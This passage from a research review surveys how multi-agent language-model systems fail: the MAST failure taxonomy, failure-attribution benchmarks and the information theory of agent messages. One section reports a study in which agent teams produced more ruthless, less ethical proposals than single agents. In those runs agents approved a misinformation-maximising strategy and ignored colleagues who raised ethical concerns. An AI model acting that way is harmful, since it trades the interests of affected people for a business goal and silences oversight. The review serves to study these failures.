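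Anthropic's research system fits this division, since the subagents gather material and one lead agent combines the findings. Anthropic also conceded much of Yan's case in its post. In a passage that Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes, the company said multi-agent systems were a poor fit where agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another. It added that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

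Reading still involves decisions. If one subagent counts only current board members and another includes those who left during the year, the combined list will be wrong in the same way as the mismatched game. But the findings are usually independent of each other, so a mistake in one is less likely to affect the rest.

Both companies have since moved closer to each other's position. Cognition announced in April 2026 that Devin now used several agents in "a few specific flows". In one, a separate agent reviews code, which is mostly reading. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe, according to ZenML's summary. Cognition also runs manager agents that direct others on week-long jobs, so its agents now divide up more than the reading. The company reports that models still need better training in how to delegate and communicate. The bug counts show that the reviewer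 is useful, but not that it finds more than Devin would by checking its own work with the same number of tokens.

ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026) reports that Anthropic now advises developers to build a strong single agent first and add others only for a demonstrated need. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of adding a feature to a large project. The main agent writes the feature, while subagents can take on side tasks, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins. Carlini's compiler shows that many agents can also write code at the same time if version control and tests expose their conflicts.

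### Better results, worse conduct

All these comparisons measure whether agents finish the task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also measures how the agents did it. The researchers, from Anthropic and two research programmes, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1.

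Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs modelled on cases in which US regulators had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory loans. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced a proposal. The single agent had the same list of roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its own proposal. This controls for the effect of the role names, but not for the extra work of actually exchanging emails.

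The other two tasks involved programs. One program recommended news articles, and the researchers had given false stories more views on average. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with treatment costing eight times as much as discharge. Either program could score better on the business goal by behaving worse.

A language model graded the consulting proposals on business value and on how well they followed the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. For the programs, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation they recommended or how many sepsis cases they missed. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the team's score minus the single agent's:

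| Task, with Claude Opus 4.1 | Business goal | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 |

Single agents refused consulting jobs more often than teams did, and refusals earned perfect ethics scores and poor business scores. Refusals explain only part of the ethics gap, which was 2.92 points on the original seven-point scale and 2.27 points after the researchers removed every refusal. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. The teams' business advantage is less certain because the grading scheme rewarded cost savings and aggressive timelines, both of which favour a ruthless plan.

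The transcripts suggest that information was lost in the same way as the date format in the bank example. A manager divided the job into narrow subtasks, and any constraint it didn't write into a subtask tended to be lost. Agents that prepared financial projections or searched the web didn't consider ethics, whereas a single agent given the whole problem always did. When an agent did raise a concern by email, others ignored the concern and then stopped writing to that agent. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent that had to approve it had built a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without pointing out the conflict.

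How the team was organised made little difference across 90 variants with 3 to 16 agents, and the choice of model mattered much more. The researchers found no general ethics gap between single agents and teams with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already had low ethics scores. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished in consulting (−0.045) and sepsis treatment (−0.007), and most of the teams' business advantage disappeared too. On news recommendations, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change.

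## The failures found in recorded runs

Success rates measure how often a team of agents fails, but finding out why requires reading the logs. Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They described 14 failure modes, or recurring ways for a run to go wrong, and counted them in 1,642 traces (full logs of individual runs) from seven frameworks.

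### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

Expert annotators read 150 traces without a preset list of failures, described the problems they saw, and grouped similar ones until they found no new kinds. Social scientists call this method grounded theory. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions that had caused them.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance,

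$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The MAST annotators' agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two annotators each marked a failure mode in 10 of 100 traces at random, they would still agree on about 82 traces, nearly always because neither had marked it. If they actually agree on 98, kappa is (0.98 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.89. The MAST figure comes from only 15 traces, which is a small sample. The annotators had also worked out the definitions together, so people new to the list would probably agree less often.

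The team used OpenAI's o1 to label the full collection, with the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people agreed with 83% of the failures it reported. The shares below are therefore estimates, and they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, because one run can contain several failures.

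| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | Agents redo a step they have already completed | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognize that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| | Disobeyed task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Lost conversation history | An agent loses recent context and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
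| | Disobeyed role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | No request for clarification | An agent guesses when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
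| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on a fact that another needs | 0.8% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | A check accepts a wrong result | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | No agent checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |

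Some later papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quote category shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from an earlier version of the study.

The middle category is an imperfect measure of how often communication fails, because its largest mode, reasoning–action mismatch, can occur in a single agent. For example, an agent may conclude that it should look up the date format and then write the code without doing so. The three modes that most directly concern what agents tell each other (not asking, ignoring and withholding) add up to only 9.5%. This figure is probably too low, because a missing message can show up later as a broken requirement or a bad check, and readers of a log can seldom tell that an agent knew something it left out.

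The mix of systems also affects the totals. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, reused 1,048 of the MAST traces, of which 597 were MathChat conversations run with AG2, the fork of AutoGen. So more than a third of the whole MAST collection consists of agents discussing mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A developer whose agents write software or search the web will probably see different proportions.

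### A login that kept failing

The study's example of withheld information comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervisor agent delegates work to agents that each operate one app.

1. The supervisor asks the phone agent to retrieve some contact information, and tells it to log in with an email address as the username.
2. The phone agent reads the app's documentation and learns that the username has to be a phone number.
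3. It doesn't tell the supervisor. It tries to log in with the email address anyway, and the app rejects it.
4. The supervisor doesn't ask what the login requires. After several more exchanges and failed attempts, it marks the task as failed.

One sentence from the phone agent would probably have been enough to prevent the failure. But the run also fits two other failure modes, because the supervisor didn't ask for clarification and the phone agent acted against what it had just read. Counting failure modes doesn't show which of these mattered most.

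Unlike the coder in the bank example, the supervisor had a clue that something was missing, because it saw repeated login errors. An instruction to ask about any error that occurs twice might well have helped.

### Repairs to ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems without changing the model. Before the repairs, ChatDev with GPT-4o succeeded on 25.0% of 32 programming tasks, such as writing a chess game for two players. They had seen in the traces that the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before the two had covered all the requirements.

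The first repair changed the roles and workflow so that only the senior agent in a pair could end a discussion, and gave the reviewing agents more specific instructions. Success rose by 9.4 percentage points to 34.4%. The second repair checked the work against the task's overall goal and sent it back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program had passed review. This raised success by 15.6 points over the original, to 40.6%.

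With 32 tasks, those gains amount to three and five more working programs, so few that chance could account for much of the difference. The revision loop also makes extra model calls, and a single agent might have used those calls just as well. On HumanEval, where the original ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the repairs raised the score to 90.3% and 91.5%.

The team tested two repairs to AG2 on 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM-Plus collection. The first was a clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer. The second replaced the original agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

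| AG2 version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer prompt with verification | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The new prompt did at least as well as the new team with both models, and the new team made almost no difference with GPT-4. A developer who finds verification failures in traces should therefore try asking for verification in the prompt before adding an agent to do it.

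### Whether better models are enough

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to remove these failures, because many come from how people design the systems. Their repairs support part of this, since changing the design helped while the model stayed the same. But they didn't test a much better model in an unchanged design, and their traces came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that are now old.

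AutoGen's small pilot of 12 tasks varied both the model and the conversation structure. Switching to GPT-4 prevented most of the two-agent system's failures to stop, and using a group chat prevented all of them, even with the weaker model.

Researchers have since applied MAST to newer models. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM Research on traces from ITBench, in which agents handle jobs such as finding the cause of a fault in a computer system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the taxonomy on agents running three models from the second half of 2025. In all three, incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones more sharply than any other mode:

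| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Bad checking clearly remained a problem in models after GPT-4o. But the last column shows that half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a check that accepted something wrong, so finding this label on a failed run doesn't establish that the bad check caused the failure.

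In October 2026, *Ask Your Advisor* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model. On the software repairs in SWE-bench, verification failures were common however the system arranged the consultations. Agents there often ignored advice when they did not control when they received it. Ignored input was much rarer on τ²-bench, another test in the same study, and it is a minor failure mode in MAST's counts. Its frequency evidently depends on the task and on how a system brings the agents together. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that different models fail in characteristically different ways.

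So Cemri and colleagues seem to be right that newer models still need help, at least with checking. Nobody in these studies reran the original seven frameworks with newer models, which would test this directly. A 2026 model might repeat far fewer steps in the original ChatDev.

MAST also covers only some of the ways that agent systems fail. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub while building and maintaining such systems, and 63% of them belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) says that three of MAST's failure modes, step repetition, lost history and conversation resets, require a shared process and so don't arise when each agent holds its own context, as when agents work for different owners. Those three modes make up 20.7% of MAST's failures.

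### Finding the agent and step at fault

Knowing that a run contains a bad check doesn't help a developer much if they don't know where to look in a log of 100 steps. Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test for this task.

They look for the decisive error, which is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. When there are several, the earliest one counts:

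$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the original run, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In the bank example, the planner could have passed along the date format, or the tester could have asked for it before writing any tests. Either correction would have prevented the failure, so the rule attributes the failure to the planner, which acted first.

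Who&When contains 184 logs of failed attempts at questions that mostly require web searches and other tools. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 logs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that Microsoft researchers designed by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours finding the decisive errors. On their first pass they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

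Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: it reads one step at a time and stops at the first that looks like a mistake.
- Binary search: it decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part, and so on down to one step.

These are averages over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the question:

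| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from two different methods. Reading the whole log at once helps the model identify the agent but makes it harder to locate the step. Going through the log step by step is more precise, though the model can stop at an early mistake that the agents later corrected. Even the best method barely beat random choice at finding the step. On the short logs, all three methods tested did worse than chance at this when the model didn't have the correct answer to the task, and on the longest logs their step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

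The errors partly cancelled out over many logs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. A developer deciding which agent to improve could have used that result, even though most of the methods' verdicts on steps were wrong.

By August 2026, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues had built a system that, using Claude Opus 5, correctly identified the step responsible for the failure in 55.2% of the short logs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it works. The system first turns the log into a graph. Each node describes what an agent received and produced, and an edge links two steps if the later one reused part of the earlier one in a way connected with the failure. A second agent then starts near the visible symptom and works backwards, shifting the blame to an earlier step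 only if it can confirm from the original log that the fault came from there.

Most of the improvement since 2025 came from better models. With the plain all-at-once method and no access to the correct answer, GPT-4o found the step in 13.5% of the short logs, and Opus 5 found it in 46.4%. The graph added 8.8 points. Layout mattered much more for older models, apparently because stronger models can work out the structure of a conversation without that help. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4%, but Opus 5 only from 46.4% to 48.8%.

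The long Magentic-One logs remain difficult. Liao, Zhai and colleagues published the best result on them in October 2026, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their system identified the correct agent 74.14% of the time and the correct step 32.76% of the time (19 of 58 logs, against 17 for the best earlier methods). It follows errors from step to step and separately searches for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing. Without the loop search, its step accuracy on the short logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Bakish and colleagues had already passed that 50.0%, which the Liao and Zhai paper calls the best yet.

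*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracy up to 8.27% higher than earlier methods. However, its method uses the correct answer to the task, which developers usually have during testing but often lack once real users arrive.

A method can also score highly on such a test without using the log's contents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes one set of retail tasks on which always blaming the last step is right 96% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether each failure has a single cause and offers a benchmark whose expert labels allow several defensible answers.

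Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, avoids the experts' guesswork. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. But inserted errors can look different from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help predict the labels. In another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, it found that a classifier reading one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones.

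### Errors in runs that succeed

Agents also make many mistakes that don't decide the result. Huang and colleagues call these implicit failures, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for them in 1,828 traces: the MAST traces they had reused and 780 new ones from web research. At least one appeared in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. Two people checked a sample of the results. They both accepted 64 of the 73 errors that both had reviewed, but also found 21 that the model had missed.

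The MASIF team then recorded what became of each of the 3,044 errors:

| What happened next | Share |
|---|---|
| Little of interest, such as a retry, a lucky escape or a timeout | 36.6% |
| The same agent corrected the error | 20.3% |
| The error stayed in the work | 17.6% |
| The same agent found another way to proceed | 14.3% |
| An orchestrator or planner changed course | 9.8% |
| Another agent, not in charge, repaired it | 1.4% |

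Agents corrected or worked around their own errors 1,054 times, while other agents without a managing role did so for them 42 times. This is a poor result, since catching each other's errors is one of the main reasons for using several agents, although some of these systems had few agents in a position to review anything.

To find out whether the errors mattered, Huang and colleagues restarted runs from the point of an error. In one version they left the error in place, and in the other they replaced it with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 50 failed and 50 successful runs for each of seven combinations of system and test, generating new ones with the model Qwen3.6-27B where they had too few. The table shows how often restarts from failed runs ended in success:

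| System and test | Error left in place | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, GSM-Plus | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The first four gains are too large to be due to chance, but the last three differences could be. The three largest gains are all on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where a correction from a stronger model can come close to supplying the answer. Fixing one step did little or nothing on the long web tasks, perhaps because the agents had many more chances to make mistakes afterwards.

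These results also make it harder to identify a decisive error. If correcting an error rescues the run, the error was decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition, even if the MASIF judge had classed it as not deciding the outcome. On GSM-Plus, 42.1% of restarts from failed runs succeeded with nothing corrected. When luck affects outcomes that much, a correction can only change a run's chance of success. To measure that change, a developer has to restart the run many times with and without the correction, whereas the experts who labeled Who&When had to judge it from a single log.

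## What a message must contain for a joint decision

The log of an ordinary run rarely shows what an agent knew but left out of its messages. Chu and Shen therefore invented tasks in which they knew every fact each agent held and could calculate the best possible answer. They could then check what the agents sent and what the last agent concluded from it.

They separate three requirements for communication to work:

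- Sufficiency: the form of the message can convey the facts that the decision needs.
- Selection: the sender picks out those facts and sends them.
- Utilisation: the recipient draws the right conclusion from what it receives.

The bank program could fail on any of these. If the planner could send only a percentage estimate of how complete the specification was, it could not convey the date format. If it can write freely but omits the client's remark, selection has failed. If the coder reads that the day comes first and still counts 3 April under March, the problem is utilisation. A developer would fix the first with a different message format, the second with better instructions to the sender, and the third with a more careful reader.

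### Two honest opinions about a connector

Suppose one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are each equally likely to be type A or type B. The agents have to decide whether the delivery matches the order.

The first agent sees that the customer ordered connector A. Half of all deliveries are A, so it reports a 50% chance of a match. It would have reported 50% for an order of B too. The second agent is in the same position. Both reports are correct, but neither reveals which connector the agent saw. Further rounds don't help, because each agent could have predicted the number it hears. But if either agent names its connector, the other can tell whether the order and delivery match.

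The two agents also agree from the start, so a system that stops when its agents agree would stop immediately. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use an equivalent example to show that agreement between honest, rational people can be far from the truth. They prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the two sides' information consists of substitutes, meaning roughly that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. The connector types are complements, because each is useless alone but together they settle the decision.

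### Measuring what a probability leaves out

Chu and Shen score predictions by log loss. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A correct forecast made with certainty therefore has zero loss, and a forecast of 50% has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. The entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest possible average loss when predicting $Y$ from $Z$.

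Let $Y$ be the outcome, $S$ what all the agents know, and $U$ all their private evidence taken together. Let $P^*$ be the list of probabilities that the agents would report if each calculated perfectly from its own evidence. The reporting loss is

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U) = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*).$$

It measures how much the private evidence could still teach someone who already has everyone's exact probabilities. For the connectors, a reader with both reports is stuck at 50%, while a reader with both types is certain:

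$$\Delta_P = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - 0 = \log 2.$$

That is one bit, which is all the uncertainty there was. The reporting loss can never be negative, for the same reason that passing text on cannot add information. The formula assumes perfect reports, so it measures only the loss from the message format. An agent that estimates badly adds further loss.

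### When probabilities are enough

In another task, three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty. All three also see the result of a shared inspection. The sensors' errors are independent given the machine's true state, so exact probabilities contain all the information the decision needs, and $\Delta_P = 0$.

The probabilities still have to be combined correctly. It is easiest to do this with odds, where a probability $p$ becomes $O = p/(1-p)$. If $O_S$ is the odds from the shared information alone and $O_i$ the odds that agent $i$ reports, then

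$$O_{\text{joint}} = \frac{O_1 O_2 \cdots O_n}{O_S^{\,n-1}}.$$

Suppose the inspection, which is right 75% of the time, indicates a fault, giving odds of 3 to 1. Two sensors also indicate a fault, so their agents each multiply 3 by 7/3 and report odds of 7, or 87.5%. The third sensor indicates no fault, so its agent multiplies 3 by 3/7 and reports odds of 9/7, or about 56%. The product of the three reports is 63, but every agent has counted the inspection, so it appears in the product three times instead of once. Dividing by $3^2$ leaves the correct odds of 7, or 87.5%. Without the correction, the group would be 98% sure of a fault.

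With Qwen3.5 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters, corrected pooling gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings that Chu and Shen tested. When the inspection was informative, the average log loss was 0.398 with the correction and 0.638 without it. However, the probability reports took 33.6 tokens and four model calls, while the three raw readings took 24 tokens to send and one call to interpret.

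The same formula fails when the facts are complements. This is why, in Chu and Shen's product-matching test, pooling probabilities gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding specifications gave it in all 60. The test added capacity and operating temperature to the connector task. It had 64 combinations of order and product, four of which the researchers set aside for development. Both Qwen models reported exact probabilities, so the errors came from the message format.

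Even 44 out of 60 makes the pooled reports look more useful than they are. Under the task's rules, 46 of the full 64 combinations are mismatches, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 46 times, the same number as with perfectly pooled probabilities.

To test the reporting loss more finely, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a sensor reading and one bit of a code. The bits meant something only in combination, and adding noise made that combined clue worth more or less. The table compares the theoretical loss with how much worse pooled probabilities did than a reader that had all the facts:

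| Theoretical reporting loss | Measured, Qwen 27B | Measured, Qwen 9B (valid answers only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.244 |
| 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.338 |
| 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.551 |

The larger model's results stayed within 0.020 of the theory in all nine settings, but the smaller model's did not. In a separate series, the smaller model's measured penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.375 while the theoretical loss fell from 0.393 to 0.074, because the model made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the full facts. The formula is therefore a good guide to the loss from a format only when the agents make few errors of their own.

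### Asking before answering

Agents that send facts must choose which facts to send. In the lookup task, one agent has a maintenance manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each of $K$ error codes, and another agent knows which code the machine is showing.

If the agent with the manual has to send one message without knowing the code, it needs about $K$ bits. With fewer, two different manuals would sometimes produce the same message, and the reader would get at least one entry wrong for one of them. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that tolerating some errors does not change this much. In the proof that *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reproduces, a reader that may be wrong a third of the time still needs a message of at least

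$$K\left(1 - H_b(\tfrac{1}{3})\right) \approx 0.08K \text{ bits},$$

where $H_b(\tfrac{1}{3}) \approx 0.918$ is the entropy of an event with a one-in-three chance. The requirement still grows in proportion to the manual.

If the agent with the code speaks first, it needs $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits to name the code, and the other agent replies with one bit. For 1,024 codes, the total is 11 bits, compared with about 1,024 for the whole table or at least 84 for the error-prone version.

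Chu and Shen tested this on 100 manuals of 16 or 64 entries, with a limit of 64 tokens for all messages. Agents sent entries in a form such as "E017=1", so a sender that didn't know the code could fit only seven. Those seven included the relevant entry in 29 cases. The final agent had to guess in the rest, and got 74 of 100 right overall. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models got 100 of 100. When everyone knew the code from the start, asking made no difference.

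Letting a model choose the entries made the blind message worse. Seven entries would have fitted, but the 27B model sent an average of 4.9 and the 9B model 2.8, and they scored 69 and 66 respectively. This was partly because the instructions advised sending at most five. A similar problem occurred in the fuller connector task when the agents spoke in turn. The first speaker had three relevant facts, which would have fitted in its allowance of 21 tokens, but its instructions suggested sending at most two. The larger model's group got 53 of 60 right, and all seven errors involved a missing necessary fact. A cautious rule about message length can therefore cause omissions that look like poor judgement by the model.

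However, asking first took three model calls instead of one, and the 27B model processed 12,203 tokens per case instead of 4,680. Part of the advantage of asking came from the wordy format of the entries. When the researchers packed the table into hexadecimal digits, all 64 entries and the code fitted within 33 tokens, and the blind message did as well as asking.

Some agents failed to ask at all. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, most often by sending an empty message. Asking first scored 35 of 50, compared with 37 for the fixed blind message. Gemma's answer was correct whenever both the code and the right entry arrived. The 9B Qwen model occasionally omitted the code too. In 17 of its 18 errors of this kind, across question-and-reply and open discussion, the final agent had complete confidence in its wrong answer, so a developer could not have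 used that confidence to detect the omission.

There is some evidence that requests matter in less artificial settings. In *Consilience* (2026), which tests groups whose members hold different facts, one system's accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points when the option to seek new evidence was removed.

### Facts that arrive and go unused

The complete table of 1,024 entries, written in hexadecimal, fit into at most 251 tokens. The 27B model received the whole table and the code, but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly when it had up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning. With the same input and up to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. Three errors are not many, but missing information cannot explain them because the input was identical. The compact message moved work from the sender to the reader, which had to find the right digit by counting and then decode it.

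An agent can also do well while paying little attention to the messages it receives. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) describes verifiers that may rebuild the case for an answer from the evidence and discount another agent's explanation. This protects them from corrupted explanations, but good explanations also have little effect.

Chu and Shen tested small models on synthetic tasks. The agents chose facts from a numbered list, and software copied the values into the messages, so no agent could misstate a fact or fail to recognise one. The coder in the bank example has no such list. Chu and Shen suggest testing their approach on HiddenBench, where groups discuss written scenarios. The theoretical limits hold for any model, but larger models may omit or misread facts at very different rates.

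### Proposed actions and stated confidence

Agents often share only the action each would take, which conveys even less than a probability. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information this can leave out. The following case is a concrete version of its simplest example. Two agents each inspect one half of a machine, which should keep running unless both halves are faulty. Both are faulty 20% of the time, and the other three combinations each occur 26.7% of the time.

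Suppose two agents each inspect one half of a machine, which should stop only if both halves are faulty. An agent that finds no fault is certain the machine should run. An agent that finds a fault still thinks there is a 57% chance that the other half is sound, so it also proposes to keep running. Both agents therefore make the same proposal whatever they find, and the group is wrong 20% of the time. If they state their probabilities instead, each can tell whether the other found a fault (57%) or not (100%), and the group is always right.

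In the connector task, the probabilities were as uninformative as the actions are here. Both kinds of message are informative only if different findings lead to different messages. Shi and colleagues extend this to longer conversations in which each agent's clue has meaning only in combination with all the earlier ones. In one such case, the agents put the probability of "yes" at 70%, then 55%, then 45%, so they end up correctly favouring "no". Agents that state only their preferred answer say "yes" every time, and with these weights they choose wrongly in a quarter of all cases. The proof requires every clue to shift the probability at least slightly. If the first clue had no effect by itself, the first agent would always report 50%, as in the connector example.

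Probabilities help only if other agents can use them without adjustment. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues used 6-by-6 mazes to test whether language models are calibrated. Two agents each saw half the squares and exchanged four rounds of messages before every move. One wrong move ended the attempt.

With GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, stating probabilities worked no better than proposing moves, and with GPT-4.1-mini it worked slightly better. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, every model succeeded at least twice as often with corrected probabilities as with uncorrected ones.

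Some of that gain had little to do with communication. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction. GPT-5 did slightly better with the trained correction than with the rule, which suggests that its probabilities contained some useful information about each maze.

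Sending more text did not help. When agents passed on their full responses, success with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano was close to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw all the squares. Ordinary text could easily have held half a small map, so either the agents didn't send the squares that mattered or the recipients misused them, and the success rates alone can't show which.

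### Answers, reasoning and the power to persuade

When all the agents have the same question and facts, their messages contain arguments rather than evidence the others lack. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, sorted the sentences in 41,330 such conversations into five kinds: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer is unchanged. They then reran the conversations with one kind of sentence masked. The agents used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in five designs and worked on mathematics, general questions and code.

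According to the paper's abstract, removing reasoning or verification significantly lowers performance, but the effect of removing reasoning depends on the design. In a team of planner, solver and reviewer, masking reasoning cut accuracy in mathematics by 15.9 and 18.6 percentage points with the two models, as expected if the solver no longer gets a plan. In a line of three identical agents, masking reasoning raised it by 15.5 and 18.1 points. Across all 30 combinations of model, design and subject, masking reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of just 0.25 points. Masking the answers raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points.

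The results for rarer sentence types are hard to trust. In one design, statements that an answer was unchanged appeared in 0.86% of responses on code, yet masking them apparently raised accuracy from 34.9% to 100%. The second score probably covers only the few conversations that contained such a statement, so the two may not be comparable.

Chun and Ahmed also tried a repair that made agents include labelled sections for reasoning, verification and, where relevant, references to earlier responses. It fixed up to 86% of the cases that had failed because of masking, but removing the mask should have fixed most of those, since they had succeeded without it. Among cases that had failed both with and without masking, the repair fixed an average of 4% to 30%, depending on the model and subject. Simply trying again might have fixed some of these too.

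Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, isolated the effect of reasoning more cleanly. They fixed each agent's first answer, paired agents of which one was right and the other wrong, and let one revise after a single message. The message contained either the other agent's answer alone or its full reasoning as well. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model:

| Test | Wrong agents corrected: answer only | Wrong agents corrected: with reasoning | Right agents that stayed right: answer only | Right agents that stayed right: with reasoning |
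|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 38.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 42.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.8% | 80.6% | 63.3% | 34.7% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 39.1% | 51.1% | 70.7% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 56.1% | 74.6% | 63.2% | 47.4% |

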